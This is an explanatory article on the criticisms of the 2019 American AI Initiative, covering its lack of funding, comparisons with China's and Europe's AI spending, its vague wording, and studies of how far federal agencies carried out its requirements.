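# Criticisms of the American AI Initiative: funding, specificity, ethics and safety

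## What did the American AI Initiative order, and who criticised it?

The American AI Initiative is the Trump administration's first national strategy for artificial intelligence. President Donald Trump launched it on 11 February 2019 by signing Executive Order 13859. The White House's *Executive Order on Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) directs federal agencies to prioritise AI research, open more government data and computing power to researchers, prepare for regulation and technical standards, train workers, and protect American technology from rival states. It provided no new funding. Reactions ranged from praise to ridicule, and many people welcomed and criticised the order in the same statement.

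An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It can set priorities, deadlines and reporting duties, but it cannot appropriate money, which takes an act of Congress, or override the statutes that define what each agency may do. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, explained in JURIST's *President Trump and the Myth of American AI* (2019) that this is why the order is full of phrases like "consistent with applicable law" and "as appropriate". The American Action Forum, a think tank, also pointed out in *What's in the New Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) that executive orders do not apply to independent agencies. On that reading, the Initiative's plans for regulation did not cover the Federal Trade Commission, which the think tank considered the most important regulator of AI.

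### The background

The Obama administration had published a federal AI strategy in October 2016, before the 2019 initiative. Cornillie's *Trump Issues an American AI Initiative That's Short on Details, Funding* traces the policy of opening government data to AI researchers back at least that far. China followed in 2017 with a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. By the end of 2018, according to Texas Public Radio's *President Trump Signs Order To Spur Artificial Intelligence* (2019), 18 countries had released national AI strategies, half of them with promised funding. Security Magazine relayed figures of nearly $2 billion for South Korea and about $20 million each for Australia and Denmark.

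In preparation, the White House set up the Select Committee on AI in May 2018. This interagency body under the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had members from the Defense, Commerce and Energy departments, the National Science Foundation and several others. That December, the White House invited the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Qualcomm to a listening session. O'Brien (2019) reported in *Trump calls for investment in artificial intelligence* that leaders from industry and universities had been pressing the administration for a national strategy.

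### What the order contains

Section 1 of the White House text sets out five principles. The United States must drive breakthroughs in AI; develop technical standards and lower barriers to testing and deployment; train workers; foster public trust while protecting "civil liberties, privacy, and American values"; and open foreign markets to American AI while keeping critical technology from rivals. The six objectives in section 2 largely overlap with these principles. They are sustained investment in research, better access to federal data and computing, fewer barriers to the use of AI, secure technical standards, a trained workforce, and an action plan to protect the American lead. Only "implementing agencies" have to pursue these objectives, and under section 3 the co-chairs of the Select Committee choose those agencies.

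Under Section 4, heads of agencies that perform or fund research "shall consider AI as an agency R&D priority", as appropriate to their missions. They must take that priority into account in budget proposals from fiscal year 2020 onwards and budget an amount "appropriate for this prioritization", but the order sets no figure or minimum. The reporting duties are firmer. Each year, after the president's budget goes to Congress, the agencies must describe their plans to OSTP and to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the budget and reviews regulations. Within 90 days of receiving their appropriations, they must also name the programmes that the priority covers and estimate the spending on each. Both reports go through NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. The estimates mattered because, as Cornillie noted, the government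 had not yet released any estimate of what its agencies spent on AI in a year.

Section 5, on data and computing, applies more widely than the other provisions because it requires the heads of all agencies to review their data and models. They must look for material that outside AI researchers could use, improve its inventories, and consider researchers' feedback when deciding what to improve first. Before releasing more, agencies must identify the obstacles, including privacy and civil liberties protections for the people whose information is in the data. Six agencies with large computers (Defense, Commerce, Energy, Health and Human Services, NASA and the National Science Foundation) must give AI work priority on those machines, again "to the extent appropriate". Some of this was already under way, and American Action Forum observed that section 5 echoed the recently signed OPEN Government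 Data Act, which makes machine-readable release the default for non-sensitive data.

Section 6 covered regulation and standards. It required OMB to write a memorandum to all agencies on how to approach AI in the industries they oversee. The memorandum was meant to advance innovation while upholding civil liberties, and to find ways of reducing barriers to the use of AI. OMB had to publish a draft for comment first. Implementing agencies with regulatory powers then had to review their legal authority over AI and send OMB an "Agency AI Plan" for following the memorandum. American Action Forum thought this could lead to deregulation as agencies adjusted their policies to fit. Section 6 also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to plan federal work on technical standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI systems. The plan had to cover which standards the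 government most needed and which standards bodies its agencies should join.

Section 7, on the workforce, requires agencies that give educational grants to consider AI a priority within their existing fellowship and service programmes, which range from high school training to awards for young university faculty. The agencies must also prefer American citizens where the law permits. The section creates no new programme. Section 8 requires the president's national security adviser to organise an action plan for protecting the American advantage in AI from foreign rivals, in line with a presidential memorandum issued the same day as the order. The plan could be classified in whole or in part.

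Section 9 oddly defines AI as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI". Under Section 10, agencies carry out the order "subject to the availability of appropriations", and their legal authority does not change. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a university that never received the promised data, or a citizen whose privacy an agency overlooked, could not sue under it. The pressure to comply had to come from inside the executive branch, chiefly from the White House and OMB.

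Most of the tasks with dates fell due within six months.

| Due | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2019 (90 days) | OMB | Ask the public which federal data and models need better access or quality; investigate the barriers |
| 12 May 2019 (90 days) | Select Committee | Recommend measures on AI education and the workforce |
| 11 June 2019 (120 days) | OMB | Update guidance on agencies' inventories of data and source code |
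| 11 June 2019 (120 days) | National security adviser | Give the president the plan for protecting the American advantage |
| 10 August 2019 (180 days) | All agencies | Consider ways to improve the data that researchers want most |
| 10 August 2019 (180 days) | Select Committee | Report on cloud computing for federally funded AI research |
| 10 August 2019 (180 days) | OMB | Issue the memorandum on regulation |
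| 10 August 2019 (180 days) | NIST | Issue the plan on technical standards |
| 180 days after the OMB memorandum | Implementing agencies with regulatory powers | Submit Agency AI Plans |

### Critics and supporters

Business groups welcomed the order most warmly. In *Business Leaders Applaud Administration's AI Initiative* (2019), Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wanted investment in research and in workers' skills. The Council on Competitiveness (2019) had long called for research spending on fast-moving technologies and took the order as support for that. ITI, a trade group for technology companies, wanted federal research to put AI first, and the software makers' association BSA told CIO Dive that it looked forward to working with the White House on the details. Steve Harris of Dell EMC Federal, which sells computing to the government, thought the order was useful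 even without money because some agencies did not feel empowered to invest in AI and their technology chiefs needed a mandate. These statements mostly date from the first day or two after the order, so they are better evidence of what industry hoped for than of what the Initiative did.

Not every company agreed. Amir Husain, chief executive of the Texas AI developer SparkCognition, asked Cornillie, "What exactly is the strategy?" Husain wanted new funding and found none in the initiative.

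Think-tank experts generally liked the Initiative's aims but had doubts about the means. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation wanted the White House to ask Congress for more research money and to resist export restrictions on AI. An expert at George Mason University's National Security Institute also feared that the protection plan in section 8 could become an excuse for export controls. Darrell West argued in Brookings' *Assessing Trump's artificial intelligence executive order* that without extra funding the Initiative "likely will fall flat", and that agencies have incentives to follow their own plans whatever the White House wants. West also thought that the Defense Department was far ahead of most domestic departments, which had few people with AI skills and little money for the work.

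In *Trump's Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Caleb Watney (2019), then at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the order a good first step. But he thought it was unlikely to influence agency heads much, because they already had many competing priorities. He recommended that Congress provide dedicated funds, pay enough to attract technical staff and require regular progress reports. He also wanted Congress to make it easier for foreign graduates to stay in the United States, which the order does not address.

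American Action Forum was less sure that the government needed to spend more on research. The total might already be right but spread across the wrong mix of technologies, in which case moving existing funds to AI would be sensible. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence and security think tank, disagreed. In CNAS's *White House AI Executive Order and DoD AI Strategy* (2019), he warned that "cannibalizing" other science budgets would hurt the country in the long run. Scharre's colleagues were mostly more positive. Gregory Allen valued the formal place that AI would now have in budget requests. Kara Frederick acknowledged that the order lacked detail but did not mind, because she saw its purpose as signalling where the country should invest.

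Three academics spoke to O'Brien about the Initiative. Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT wanted investment to match that of other countries, above all China. Kate Crawford, co-director of the AI Now Institute at New York University, welcomed the push for research but wanted a detailed plan and serious attention to ethical problems. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University saw promise in the data provisions because standards for sharing medical records could lead to better diagnosis and treatment. Bradford Newman, an attorney campaigning for a new AI regulator, complained in O'Brien's report that the plan did too little for workers who might lose their jobs. ACM SIGAI, a computing society's AI group, was more neutral in *AAII and EAAI* (2019), saying that the Initiative needed implementation details and that the promised comment periods gave researchers a chance to influence them.

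In a harsher essay in JURIST, Calo applauded the White House for taking up AI and for the order's references to privacy and civil liberties, but concluded that the order accomplished nothing of substance. Calo disliked the phrase "American AI", since AI is a set of techniques with roots in several countries, and worried that talk of a race would encourage export controls and a preference for citizens in research. Calo proposed instead to build expertise inside agencies and change how government buys AI, so that officials could audit the systems they paid for and the public could challenge their decisions.

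The most scornful criticism came from the business magazine *Fortune*. In *President Trump's A.I. Plan Is Management Consultant Fluff*, Lashinsky (2019) admitted to finishing the document unsure what it was about. Lashinsky argued that agencies could already work on standards, education and data sharing without an executive order, and that a president serious about a national goal would create something like DARPA, the defence research agency founded under Eisenhower.

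So hardly anyone wanted the order withdrawn. The most common complaint was the lack of funding, which no executive order can provide. The administration replied that appropriations were up to Congress. That is legally correct, but it does not fully answer Castro's point, because a president can ask Congress for money.

### What followed

Later presidents and Congress either built on the Initiative or made AI policy separately from it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes most of these steps in order in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

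- 17 November 2020: OMB issued the memorandum on regulation, M-21-06, fifteen months after its due date.
- December 2020: Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which set principles for the government's own use of AI and required agencies to list their uses.
- 1 January 2021: The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law. It put federal coordination of AI research on a statutory footing, with a White House office and an advisory committee.
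- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI, with over 100 requirements for agencies.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revoked Biden's order on returning to office, through Executive Order 14148.

The revocation did not affect the 2019 order. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told MeriTalk that the work under Biden's order had largely matched Trump's first-term priorities for AI.

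Executive Order 13859 appears to still be in force. In September 2025, GAO described it as in effect and counted at least a dozen of its instructions among the government's current AI requirements, including a duty to advise a National Council for the American Worker that no longer exists. The White House page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* lists four more AI orders between then and June 2026, none with a title that suggests a repeal. In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to call the technology "super intelligence", but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the legal definition of AI did not change.

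## Did it bring new money, and how did it compare with China's and Europe's plans?

Critics and defenders agreed that the order came without money but disagreed about how much that mattered. Critics thought a strategy without a budget would change little while China and Europe spent far more. Defenders answered that only Congress can appropriate funds and that private investors were already funding AI. Federal agencies have since published enough spending figures to check parts of both positions.

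### The complaint

Amir Husain complained to Cornillie that there was no new funding. Daniel Castro liked the order better, but Vanian (2019), in the *Fortune* article *Trump's Artificial Intelligence Initiative Needs to Show Us the Money*, quoted him as saying that a transformative initiative would have to "do more than reprogram existing funds". Reprogramming means taking money that an agency already has and using it for something else. Castro worried that AI would grow only at the expense of other work.

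Tae Wan Kim, a business ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Vanian that the missing funding figure matters because researchers use such figures to judge whether grants may follow. Schools had a similar problem. Tess Posner, head of the education nonprofit AI4ALL, told Education Week that standards, teaching resources and career pathways would all require new funding (Herold, 2019, *Trump Calls for New AI Workforce-Development Efforts, But Offers No New Money*).

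Darrell West at Brookings made the most dramatic comparison. He cited testimony to Congress by Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that the federal government invested only $1.1 billion in unclassified AI technology, and wrote that China was committing $150 billion over the next decade. The figure for China is wrong in an important way, as the comparison with China below shows.

### From a priority to a budget

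The duties in section 4 of the order fit into the normal budget process. An agency such as the Department of Energy's Office of Science includes an amount for AI in its budget proposal, which OMB can change before the president sends the whole budget to Congress. Congress decides how much to appropriate, and the agency then reports its expected AI spending through NITRD.

The reporting is complicated because much AI research happens inside projects about something else. NITRD therefore counts "core" AI, where AI is the main subject, and adds a "crosscut" of AI work within other kinds of computing research. For example, Federal Budget IQ's *White House Report Increases Focus on AI* (2019) lists the Office of Science's fiscal 2020 request as $119.5 million for AI, of which $71 million was core. The rest came from programmes for large computers and their applications.

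The order therefore affects the proposal before the appropriation and the report after it, but not the appropriation itself. This fits Ryan Calo's point about the limits of presidential power.

When Trump signed the order, nobody had a good count of existing AI spending. Cornillie's colleagues at Bloomberg Government found about $592 million in unclassified AI contracts across the government in fiscal 2018. The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2019 included about $1.9 billion for AI-related programmes, and DARPA alone had pledged more than $2 billion over five years. These numbers cannot be added together, because the first covers contracts already awarded, the second is a request that includes development and testing as well as research, and the third is a multi-year pledge. Even for the Pentagon alone, the total depends on the definition used. In September 2019 Michael Kratsios, the government's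 chief technology officer, put the Pentagon's AI investments at nearly $1 billion, about half of the earlier request.

### The replies

Mark Muro of Brookings told Herold that because the order left funding to Congress, it would mainly work as a "signaling mechanism to Congress" to favour AI in later budgets. If so, the order should be judged by whether those budgets did favour AI.

Sujai Hajela, chief executive and co-founder of the networking company Mist, gave a fuller defence in *What critics get wrong about the 'American AI Initiative'*, first published by TechCrunch. Hajela argued that AI, unlike the space race, did not need huge government spending to happen. Venture capital for AI companies had risen 72% in 2018, to $9.3 billion, and the research firm IDC expected federal investment in AI to grow by more than half each year until 2021. Hajela thought even a purely symbolic order could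 help by persuading an investor to back an AI start-up or encouraging a university to open a new line of research.

This is a good answer to the claim that American AI would run short of money without federal funding, but a weaker one on research. Venture capitalists invest in companies that might earn a return, and they have little reason to fund open-ended work at universities. Ian Buck, an executive at the chipmaker Nvidia, had made that point in a 2018 statement that Vanian quoted. He said that nothing replaces federal support for fundamental research, because startups later build on its results. Nvidia had an interest in more AI research, as Hajela had in AI startups.

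### What the agencies spent

In September 2019, the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD Supplement to the President's FY2020 Budget* (2019) gave the first official figure, a White House request for $973.5 million for non-defence AI research in fiscal 2020. An opinion piece in The Hill, *Why we need to invest more in AI*, called this "not enough". Agencies had collected no comparable data for earlier years, so it's impossible to say whether it was an increase. But Federal Budget IQ calculated that the request for all computing research under NITRD, including AI, was $5.5 billion, or 3.4% less than the year before. The first budget after the order therefore looked much like what Castro had feared, with AI made a priority while the total shrank.

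In its next budget, for fiscal 2021, the White House asked for $1.5 billion for non-defence AI research, according to NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard*. That was 54.3% more than its previous request and 34.4% more than Congress had enacted for 2020. A White House fact sheet credited the Initiative for the increase and announced more money for military AI, including $459 million at DARPA. The budget came with a plan to double non-defence AI research by fiscal 2022.

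The table shows what followed, in billions of dollars. "Enacted" is what Congress provided, and "actual" is what agencies reported afterwards.

| Fiscal year | Non-defence AI research: request | Non-defence AI research: latest figure | Including defence: latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.97 | 1.43 (actual) | no full figure |
| 2021 | 1.50 | 1.75 (actual) | 2.41 (actual) |
| 2022 | 1.67 | 1.73 (enacted) | 2.55 (enacted) |
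| 2023 | 1.84 | – | 3.12 (actual) |
| 2024 | – | 3.11 (actual) | 3.91 (actual) |
| 2025 | – | 3.34 (estimate) | 4.19 (estimate) |
| 2026 | 2.19 | – | 2.82 (request) |

The figures for 2020 come from the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2022 Budget* (2021), and those for 2024 onwards come from its *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026). For those three later years, the non-defence amounts are the totals minus the Pentagon's entries.

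Whether the government met the doubling target depends on the starting point. Twice the 2020 request is $1.95 billion. Congress enacted $1.73 billion for 2022, but actual spending in 2021 was 14% above the amount enacted for that year, and a similar difference in 2022 would have carried the total just past the target. Twice actual 2020 spending is $2.85 billion, which agencies had reached by 2024, though Trump was out of office for most of that period.

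Defence research is the easiest part of these figures to misread. The Pentagon first published its direct spending on AI research in the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2023 Budget* (2022), so totals from before and after that report are not comparable. Even the report's opening letter, by the director of the White House science office, presents a $1.8 billion rise in the request for all computing research as a sign of the Biden administration's commitment. A few pages later, the council attributes the rise to the Pentagon reporting its AI numbers for the first time. NITRD's online dashboard is also inconsistent about defence, because its text describes non-defence research but its list of agencies includes Pentagon offices.

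### New money or new labels?

An agency can report more AI research without new funding by moving money from other work or relabelling existing work as AI. Bloomberg Government's *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget* found signs of relabelling. Of 254 AI-related activities that appeared in both the 2019 and 2020 budget requests, more than 70 had no recognisable AI component in the 2019 request but were described as involving AI in the 2020 one. The analysts acknowledged that some of these programmes may have added machine learning to older tools.

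The same question applies on a larger scale to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research. Their reported AI research funding grew from $324 million in 2020 to $1.27 billion in 2024, and this growth made up more than half of the non-defence increase. Much of the growth was in data management and analysis, a category NIH counted as about 10% AI in 2020 and 40% in 2024. Biologists took up machine learning quickly in those years, so the change need not be an accounting trick, but a larger AI share of a data programme is not the same as a new AI programme.

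Still, the whole increase cannot have come out of other computing research. Non-defence agencies reported $3.8 billion of computing research outside AI in 2020 and $4.5 billion in 2024. This 19% growth roughly matched inflation, while AI research more than doubled. Scharre's fear that AI would take money from other science therefore did not come true for computing as a whole. It may have for particular programmes, and these totals do not show whether agencies took money from sciences outside computing.

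Congress deserves much of the credit for this. For 2021, the White House requested a large increase for AI but only about $6.5 billion for all computing research, less than the $7.1 billion that agencies eventually reported for 2020. Congress enacted $7.2 billion, giving AI slightly more than the president had requested without taking the money from other computing research. Requests tend to be lower than actual spending, so the comparison is a little unfair to the White House, but its request still fairly clearly favored AI at the expense of other computing research.

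The order's most certain result is the spending reports, which NITRD says began in response to it. Another plausible result is the National AI Research Institutes, which the council notes followed the order. The first of these university-based centres, mostly led by the National Science Foundation, opened in fiscal 2020 with $33.6 million. By 2023 their annual funding was $118.5 million, a significant sum for the universities involved but a small part of the total. Most of the growth came later, after the National AI Initiative Act, a change of president and the arrival of chatbots that made AI a priority for almost everyone. Some of it would surely have happened without the order, but there is no earlier data series to show how much.

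The budget request for fiscal 2026 is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the order protects AI research. With the order still in force and Trump president again, the administration proposed $2.82 billion for AI research, 33% below the estimate for 2025. Computing research as a whole would also have fallen by 33%. The proposed cut was 22% for core AI and 46% for AI work inside other programmes. The council explains that agencies were looking for savings and that they often spend more than the request in priority areas. The estimate for 2025 did exceed the request, since the Biden administration had asked for $3.32 billion and agencies later estimated $4.19 billion. But Biden had requested more than the amount then enacted for the previous year, not a third less.

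### China's plan and the $150 billion

China's State Council published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020 and have a core AI industry worth over 150 billion yuan. By 2025 it was to make major breakthroughs in basic theory and lead the world in some technologies, with a core industry of over 400 billion yuan. By 2030 it was to be the world's main centre of AI innovation, with a core industry of over 1 trillion yuan.

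The famous $150 billion figure comes from a trillion yuan, which was worth about that much at the time. Vanian correctly described it as the intended size of an industry, while West treated it as money that China was committing. The difference is large because most of an industry's revenue comes from customers, not the state.

Critics also cited promises by Chinese cities. Hajela's article repeats a list by Thomas Davenport, a professor at Babson College: $2 billion from Beijing for an industrial park, $16 billion planned by Tianjin for its local AI industry, and $5 billion from another local government. These were pledges for industrial development over several years, so they are not comparable with an American research budget for one year.

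Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology tried to make a fairer comparison in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019). They estimated that the Chinese government spent between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion on AI research and development in 2018, including military work. They had only low to moderate confidence in this range because China publishes few of the necessary figures. They were more confident that the total was not in the tens of billions.

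That does not support West's figure of $150 billion, which spread over ten years would be $15 billion a year, nearly twice the top of the range. The American total for fiscal 2020 was probably around $2 billion, counting the non-defence request and Kratsios's figure for the Pentagon. China may well have been spending more than the United States, perhaps several times more, but the two may also have been spending about the same.

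The critics had a stronger case about the plans themselves. As Cornillie noted, the American order had no long-term milestones for judging success. China's plan set checkable targets for three separate years.

### Europe's plan

The European Commission published its *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* in December 2018, two months before Trump signed the order. The Commission prepared it with the member states, Norway and Switzerland. The plan called for at least €20 billion of investment in AI by the end of 2020, then more than €20 billion a year over the following decade. These were targets for combined public and private investment, so meeting them depended on many governments and thousands of companies.

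The Commission's own contribution was much smaller. It promised €1.5 billion for AI research between 2018 and 2020, a 70% increase on the previous period, and proposed at least €1 billion a year from the EU budget after that. The first promise averages about €500 million a year, well below the $973.5 million that the White House requested for non-defence AI research in fiscal 2020. National governments added their own funds. Vanian reports nearly $1.85 billion for France by 2022 and $1.3 billion over several years for the United Kingdom, then still an EU member.

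So Europe did not clearly outspend Washington on public AI research, although its headline number was about twenty times larger. The EU's advantage was that its plan specified how much the Commission would contribute and by when, and called for every member state to produce its own strategy by mid-2019. European researchers wondering about grants, as Kim's colleagues were, had at least a figure to start from.

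## Were its instructions specific enough to carry out?

The missing budget was part of a wider complaint that officials could not tell from the order what they had to achieve. Cornillie counted 11 directives to agencies with deadlines of 90 to 180 days, but no long-term milestones. After August 2019, the only remaining duties with any schedule were yearly reports and the Agency AI Plans, whose due date depended on when OMB finished its memorandum.

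Some of the 11 directives were not new either. Agencies had 180 days to bring their work on sharing data with AI researchers into line with "leveraging data as a strategic asset", a goal the administration had already set in March 2018. Cornillie thought this was good policy, but not new. That's a fairly mild criticism, since any strategy that combines existing programmes will repeat some of them.

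### Calo's objections

In JURIST, Ryan Calo called the order "mostly rhetoric", mainly because a president's power over agencies is limited. A president can dismiss the heads of agencies that are not independent but generally cannot force them to adopt a particular policy. Calo concluded that the real audience for AI policy was Congress, which can direct agencies to acquire expertise and require safety standards.

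Calo supported his complaint about the phrase "American AI" by pointing out that machine learning arguably owed its recent revival to French and Canadian computer scientists. This is a little unfair, because the text only uses the phrase to modify another noun, as in "American AI industries" or "American AI researchers". His stronger point was about the consequences of such language. The Commerce Department had recently proposed restricting exports of machine learning, and Calo argued that stopping the flow of ideas, as opposed to weapons, only makes sense to people who already see AI as a race with winners and losers. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a later Trump order about state AI laws, still uses this kind of language, linking American leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains".

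Calo objected to the preference for American citizens on similar grounds. He could not think of a serious engineering department without many students and faculty from abroad, and technology companies feared visa restrictions for the same reason. The preference matters most for the fellowships and early-career faculty awards in section 7, and is less surprising for other programmes listed there, such as direct commissions in the armed forces. Nobody outside government seems to know how far agencies applied it, because section 7 only requires them to report their plans to the co-chairs of the Select Committee.

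### The wording

The White House order supports much of the complaint. In five places it instructs officials to "consider" something, and it also uses "as appropriate" five times. An agency head can comply by considering whether to make AI a research priority and then deciding against it. The budget instruction is similarly circular, since an agency that gives AI a low priority can comply by budgeting very little for it.

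The definition of AI as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI" is worse. It uses the term it is supposed to explain and treats a technology as a kind of spending. This does little harm in section 4, where agencies have to count their spending, but it makes no sense in section 6, which required OMB to advise agencies on industries "enabled by AI". Under the definition, these would be industries enabled by federal investments in AI, although the section is plainly about AI in the wider economy. Congress had already put a conventional definition into the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, and Trump's Executive Order 13960 of December 2020 used that one.

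Other parts of the order are clear. For example, the instruction to plan federal work on technical standards specifies who must write the plan, by when, and what it must cover. Because the order contains both specific and vague instructions, it is possible to check whether agencies carried out the specific ones more often.

### What Stanford researchers could verify

The best evidence comes from three Stanford researchers, who released their first findings in December 2022. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) went through the order line by line and found 23 required actions. They then searched public sources for evidence that the responsible agency had taken each one by 23 November 2022, almost four years after Trump signed the order.

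The researchers sorted the requirements into three types. Some had a deadline. Others, which they called open-ended, required a document or outcome but set no date. The rest were ongoing duties, such as pursuing an objective or providing expertise, mostly without any particular product. The researchers judged agencies generously, counting late work as implemented and assuming good faith where the evidence was ambiguous.

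| Type of requirement | Total | Implemented | Unknown | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a deadline | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Open-ended | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Ongoing | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| All | 23 | 9 | 13 | 1 |

These figures come from the study's appendix. The summary table in its main text appears to have two column headings swapped, which makes it look as if agencies had carried out only 4% of the order instead of 39%.

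Deadlines seem to have made little difference. Agencies verifiably met 45% of the requirements that had deadlines and 40% of the ongoing duties, a gap that a single requirement could close. Of the five requirements with deadlines that they met, at least three were met late. OMB was about two months late in asking the public which federal data needed improving, the Select Committee's report on cloud computing was about 16 months late, and OMB's memorandum on regulation was also late. NIST published its standards plan in August 2019, the month it was due.

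The evidence is stronger for three of the four ongoing duties counted as implemented. Those three concern research budgets, and the evidence is the series of NITRD spending reports. "Consider AI as an agency R&D priority" is a very weak instruction, but section 4 also required agencies to report their spending, which left a record. The fourth duty was to give AI work priority on government supercomputers. The researchers cite a federal web page that lists six computing resources useful for AI research, but the list does not show that anyone received more time on them.

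The researchers could confirm a task mainly when it produced a public document, and many tasks didn't have to. The Select Committee had to send its recommendations on AI education to another government committee, not to the public. The White House could classify the plan for protecting the American advantage, so a public search might never have found it. The study's appendix on methods gives this national security requirement as an example of something not implemented, but its table lists it as unknown. "Unknown" therefore covers both work that agencies did without publicizing it and work they never did, and the true number of implemented requirements could be from nine to 22.

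Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge this limit and concede that their count gives every requirement the same weight. A reader who cares mostly about standards and research budgets could reasonably call the order a moderate success, while one who cares about access to data would find very little evidence to judge it by. The researchers also acknowledge that agencies may miss deadlines just as often in other fields, for which few comparable studies exist.

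Their explanation is that agencies lacked the expertise, leadership and staff to do the work, and that vague instructions made this worse because each agency first had to work out whether a duty applied to it. They found the same problem with Executive Order 13960, which required agencies to list their uses of AI. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration listed 36, mostly for science. Customs and Border Protection left out the facial recognition system it uses on travellers, although it had already built a public website about the system.

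These results fit Calo's argument only partly. He was right that a president depends on agencies to carry out instructions, but "nothing of substance" is too strong for an order that produced a standards plan and the first regular count of federal AI spending. Limits on presidential power also do not explain the longest delays, because OMB is part of the president's executive office and no statute prevented it from finishing a memorandum on time. Legislation produced no better results. The AI in Government Act of 2020 set four deadlines, including one for a government-wide memorandum on buying and using AI and another for a new job category for AI specialists, and agencies missed all four, according to Lawrence and colleagues.

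### The Agency AI Plans

The researchers marked only one requirement as not implemented, and it was one of the most important for regulation. Only "implementing agencies" with regulatory powers had to submit an Agency AI Plan to OMB, and the Select Committee never published a list of those agencies.

The OMB regulation memo included a five-question template for agencies to complete and post online, but it did not identify which agencies had to do so. Lawrence and colleagues asked a member of the committee which agencies these were and received no answer.

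The researchers therefore made their own list of 41 agencies. It consisted of the cabinet-level departments and agencies with regulatory powers, 19 independent regulators and the US Agency for International Development. They looked for each agency's plan at the web address that OMB had prescribed, through a general web search, on the agency's own search page and on the government's AI website. They found five of a possible 41 plans, or 12%.

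This percentage probably understates compliance. The list of 41 includes OMB, which would have had to send a plan to itself. It also includes the independent regulators, which American Action Forum thought an executive order could not bind, although OMB also addressed its memorandum to them. Without those 19, there were five plans from 22 agencies. That is still less than a quarter, and those without a plan include the Department of Transportation, whose agencies regulate aircraft and car safety.

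The five plans varied greatly in quality. The Department of Energy answered "None" to every question. That may be partly honest, since the department funds far more AI research than it regulates, but the researchers doubted that every agency had really looked for relevant powers. The Department of Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Agency for International Development also reported no statutory authority over AI. Veterans Affairs did list 14 priority uses, such as identifying patients at risk of suicide, and three sets of privacy rules that it saw as barriers.

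Only the Department of Health and Human Services produced the kind of document that the order seems to have called for. It identified 11 statutes that gave it some authority over AI, though it noted that two did not mention AI directly. It also listed 32 ongoing collections of AI-related information, 12 priority uses, ten barriers and four planned regulatory actions. Every agency received the same template, so vague instructions cannot fully explain the empty plans. Lawrence and colleagues think the difference came from work the department had already done. It had written its own AI strategy, and the Food and Drug Administration, which is part of the department, had an action plan for medical devices that use AI.

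The plans fell due on 17 May 2021, four months after Joe Biden took office, and the first Trump administration was largely to blame for that timing. If OMB had issued its memorandum by August 2019, the plans would have been due in February 2020, with almost a year of Trump's term left. A defender of that administration could argue that new leaders had little reason to chase paperwork for their predecessor's strategy, and Lawrence and colleagues accept that agencies may take an order less seriously when they doubt that it will last. But the Biden administration left the order in force, so agencies still had to write the plans.

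### Did later orders do better?

If vague wording was the main problem, more precise orders should have worked better. Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 is the most encouraging example. In Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024), a team that included Lawrence and Ho tracked the order's 150 requirements and checked what agencies had done after 90 days. The White House claimed to have completed all 21 requirements due by then. The team confirmed that agencies had fully implemented 11 and made progress on another eight, but found no conclusive evidence for the last two beyond the White House's own fact sheet.

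The team gave part of the credit to clearer tasks, responsibilities, timelines and reporting duties. The National Science Foundation, for example, had to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to shared computing power and data. It launched the pilot with ten other federal agencies and 25 outside partners. The 2019 order had told agencies with large computers to favour AI work "to the extent appropriate", which is much harder to check than whether a pilot has started.

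The figure of 19 out of 21 is not comparable with nine out of 23, because the earlier study had no category for work in progress. Counting only finished work, agencies met 52% of the deadlines in Biden's order and 45% of those in Trump's. The main difference was speed, since the Biden figure covers the first three months and the Trump figure almost four years. Other things had also changed besides the precision of the instructions. After the 2022 findings, Congress held hearings and asked agencies for regular updates, and the White House now published its own account of progress. The researchers also had some interest in their conclusion, because they believed the administration had learned from their earlier work.

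Trump's Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, by contrast, gave particular agencies particular tasks, several of them due on 11 March 2026. It aims to stop states from regulating AI in ways that the administration considers burdensome. In *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, the law firm Jenner & Block could tell clients exactly when to expect the Commerce Department's list of "onerous" state laws, but not which laws would be on it.

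The date passed without a list. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported on 24 April that three items were overdue. The other two were Commerce Department rules that would tie broadband funding to states' AI laws, and a Federal Trade Commission statement on when consumer protection law overrides state AI rules. A White House official promised more progress in the coming weeks and months, and the commission's spokesman said its statement would come "very soon". Axios added, fairly, that agencies had little time to create new policies that would survive in court.

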